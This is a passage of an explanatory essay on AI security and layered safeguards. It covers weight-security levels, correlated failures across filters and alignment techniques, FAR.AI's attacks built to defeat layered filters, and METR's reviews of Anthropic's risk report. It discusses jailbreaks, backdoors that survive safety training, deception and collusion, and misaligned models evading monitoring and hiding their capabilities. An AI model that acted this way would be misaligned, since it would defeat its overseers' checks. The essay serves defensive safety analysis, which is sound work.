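The reverse policy of guarding methods but not weights makes less sense, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore say that protecting insights requires suitable weight security as well as further measures. But they accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The maxim seems to rule out this mismatch, but it is a mistake only if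 the likely attackers can train a model of their own.

The Cathedral incident looks more serious if the concern is theft of methods. Meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models may not help someone copy the weights, but they are the kind of material that reveals methods. Neither company has said whether these contained technical details.

### How secure are developers now?

The 2026 evidence on which level leading developers meet is thin. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that most of them "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower insight levels, which are close to standard industry practice. They say developers could probably start work on level 3 today. If the same is true of weights, a typical leading developer is around SL2 and may have parts of SL3. The researchers' estimate is a cautious judgment about the industry, and they leave each company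 to assess itself.

Cathedral's test concerns a named company but covers only a small part of what RAND would examine. At SL3, any supplier with access to sensitive material has to be about as secure as the company itself. The intrusion suggests that Anthropic fell short of this requirement, though outsiders can't check without knowing which suppliers were involved. Anthropic's monitoring, however, seems to have worked at least partly.

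In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible for any developer to achieve at the time and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the top two insight levels might also need government help. They advise companies that may eventually want that much protection to start planning now for the slowest parts, such as secure buildings and staff vetting, which may take years to complete.

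## Do layered AI safeguards escape the weakest-link rule?

Guarding the weights does not stop a customer from misusing a model, or the model from doing harm on its own, so developers also stack safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it. The stack escapes the weakest-link rule because one layer can stop an attack that another misses. But the layers may all miss the same attacks, and then the stack is little better than a single layer.

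### Slices of Swiss cheese

Developers use several safeguards because none is reliable enough alone. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) note that people still find jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) despite massive efforts to stop them. They also cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a "backdoor", a bad behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove it. This failure is a reason to add more layers, but it is also evidence that layers can fail together.

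The usual picture of layered safety comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. Each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese, and the holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a Swiss cheese diagram of AI safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. The report recommends defense in depth but, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, expresses caution about how well it works, because current measures do not reliably prevent harm and there is little evidence from real-world use.

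Layering safeguards reduces risk much more when they fail independently. In an example from Dung and Mai, ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10 percent if they always fail together. In the second case, a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time would be safer than all ten.

### How much does overlap matter?

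Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between those extremes. Suppose two layers each miss a fraction *p* of attacks, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The fraction of attacks that gets past both is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the product rule for independent layers, and the second is the extra risk from overlap. If each layer misses 10 percent of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1 percent at *r* = 0, 5.5 percent at *r* = 0.5 and 10 percent at *r* = 1. More than five times as many attacks therefore get through at a correlation of 0.5 as would if the layers were independent. The correlation can also be slightly negative if each layer is good at catching what the other misses. In this example, no attacks get past both layers when the correlation is about −0.11.

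Layers' failures can be correlated even if the layers have no parts in common. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) explains this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software in 1985. Some inputs are hard for every checker, so even checkers developed separately will tend to miss the same ones. Suppose 90 percent of attacks are easy to spot and each layer misses 5 percent of them, while 10 percent are hard and each layer misses 55 percent of those. Each layer then misses 10 percent overall. Even if the two layers' misses are independent within each group, 3.25 percent of attacks get past both, and nearly all of those are hard.

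Against a fixed set of attacks, though, adding a layer can't weaken the defense as long as the existing layers keep working as before. An attack has to get past every layer, so the stack stops everything that its strongest layer stops, unlike a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. If one filter misses 5 percent of attacks and another misses 90 percent, no more than 5 percent get past both, however correlated their misses are.

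But a new layer can weaken an old one. In Ghanem's example, a human reviewer who sees a machine's verdict before forming an opinion may repeat the machine's mistakes. A developer might also test a model less carefully because it expects a filter to catch whatever the model lets through.

### Separate authors, same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to one another. The computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer, on the assumption that most of them won't share the same mistake.

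Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs. The versions were individually extremely reliable (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*), but they failed on the same inputs substantially more often than independence would predict.

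Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work, and said it tested only whether versions fail independently. Voting between versions could still be useful even if they don't.

A repeat of an earlier experiment, this time with AI programmers, suggests that AI-written programs do not fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, there were 429 cases in which at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

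Only 21 of the programs failed at all, which makes 210 possible pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different coding tools. The most common mistake was in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

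Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs, with a majority vote deciding the answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Voting helped, but one bad program had caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other programs easily outvoted it. The groups that still failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and never on more than 419, so voting seems to have removed almost all failures except those caused by the shared mistake.

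### Can one AI catch another's errors?

Using models from different companies may add less variety than a developer hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, when random guessing would give 33 percent. On another set, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another, even though each makes fewer mistakes.

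This matters when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer.

Language models also make correlated errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

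None of these numbers can go straight into the formula for two layers, because a forecasting error is not a missed attack, and Kim and colleagues measured whether models gave the same wrong answer, not whether they went wrong on the same questions. But given these studies, it is unsafe to assume that *r* is near zero just because two safeguards come from different companies.

Ghanem argues that developers should measure independence instead, and proposes a way to do it for software. A tester compares how often a checker misses flaws written by a particular AI with how often it misses flaws from other sources. If it misses the AI's flaws more often, the checker and the AI share blind spots. Ghanem expects the most independence from checks of a different kind, such as mathematical proofs or conventional analysis tools, though these cover only some flaws. Nobody has yet measured whether AIs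 that write, defend and test the same software all fail together.

### Seven techniques, seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment techniques, which aim to make a model safe through its training or design. They chose seven:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they prefer.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):** an AI does the rating, following written principles.
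- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which ideally ends up better than its teacher.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of activity inside the model that go with, say, honesty, and adjust them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own.
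- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains an AI on the result, and repeats the process.

They then considered seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Developers may refuse to use it because it is expensive or reduces performance. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn early in training to fake good behavior, or AIs may collude. In "emergent misalignment", training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Judging work may be hardly easier than doing it. Finally, a model may behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

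In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard-to-judge work | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
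| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai based these scores on argument and earlier research, not experiments. RLHF passes the cost test because companies already use it to make their products more helpful. It passes on collusion because the feedback comes from many people, with no AI involved. But it fails on capability jumps because people can't reward true statements if they can't tell which ones are true. Debate eventually has the same problem, because people could not judge a debate between much more capable AIs, just as a gorilla could not judge one between humans.

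Some of Dung and Mai's scores are less well supported than others. They pass debate on early deception because of mathematical results in which honest debaters win, but they know of no highly capable general system that uses it. In their table, they also pass iterated amplification on deception and collusion, yet they write that its AIs may be prone to both.

The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice have almost the same weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical scores, and RLHF differs only on collusion. Stacking these three may therefore add much less safety than the number of layers suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, bad generalization. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, although it is unclear whether debate works in practice or fits into today's training methods.

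Dung and Mai also favor more work on Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which have few weaknesses apart from cost. They suggest public funding because private companies are unlikely to accept that cost for fear of falling behind. Cost is an odd item on the list because it may keep anyone from installing a safeguard, but it doesn't make an installed one miss an attack.

More generally, they advise preferring techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if those techniques fail more often. The formula for two layers supports this. If one safeguard misses 10 percent of attacks, adding a second that misses half of all attacks, but independently of the first, lets 5 percent through, compared with 5.5 percent for a second that misses only 10 percent but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's.

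A developer can't get *r* from the table. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception may still fail on different occasions, and a different list of conditions would produce different overlaps. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and testing, which they consider promising additions because these methods work so differently, so a typical developer's stack could be more varied than the top rows of the table suggest. They present the exercise as exploratory, and it seems most useful as a list of overlaps to test.

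### Many weak layers or one strong one?

Some critics of defense in depth object that an intelligent attacker looks for holes in each layer, while an accident gets through only if the holes happen to line up. A state that knows of software flaws defenders haven't discovered could get through any number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs with little extra effort. A defender with a limited budget might then do better to build one very strong layer. Critics also worry that a long list of small defenses makes a system harder to analyze and distracts researchers from the main problem of making a very capable AI safe in the first place.

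How correlated the layers' failures are depends on the attacker, just as the weakest link does. Five cheap products might fail fairly independently against amateurs but all together against a state. RAND calls for layers that would each hold if the others collapsed, which is one solution but an expensive one.

One reply to the critics is that nobody yet has a layer strong enough to rely on alone. Even a convincing argument that an AI is safe could contain an unnoticed mistake, which is a reason to keep other defenses behind it. And if a strong layer did exist, a developer could still put weaker ones around it. But the critics are right that money is better spent on one layer the likely attacker can't beat than on ten that they can.

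McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, tested the worry about intelligent attackers in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025). They found that a set of filters that held up well against ordinary attacks did much worse against attacks designed with the layers in mind. They still consider defense in depth sound, but advise developers to make every refusal look the same and take the same time, so that attackers can't tell which layer blocked a request. They also recommend keeping the models used as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones, and testing the whole stack against people who know how it works. A developer who tests each layer only on its own, or uses only old attacks, may badly overestimate the protection.

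### When only one support holds

An argument that an AI is safe can have layers too. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives several reasons why catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed). Severe, widespread misalignment that the company has missed is very unlikely. If some misalignment does exist, safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm. If these reasons were independent, one could be wrong and the conclusion could still hold.

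METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was less convinced by some of them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

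This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In METR's view, most of the confidence depended on one support, but that judgment doesn't show that the other safeguards would fail.

Some of the other supports may also depend on that one. A more capable model could be better at evading monitoring and at hiding misalignment from its testers, so several reasons for confidence could weaken at once. Anthropic says its case is limited in part because models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and because capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

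METR's later work gives some reason for concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities in this area were also getting harder to measure. The ability to cause harm unnoticed is different from skill at research, and is probably even harder to measure, because a misaligned model would have a reason to hide it.
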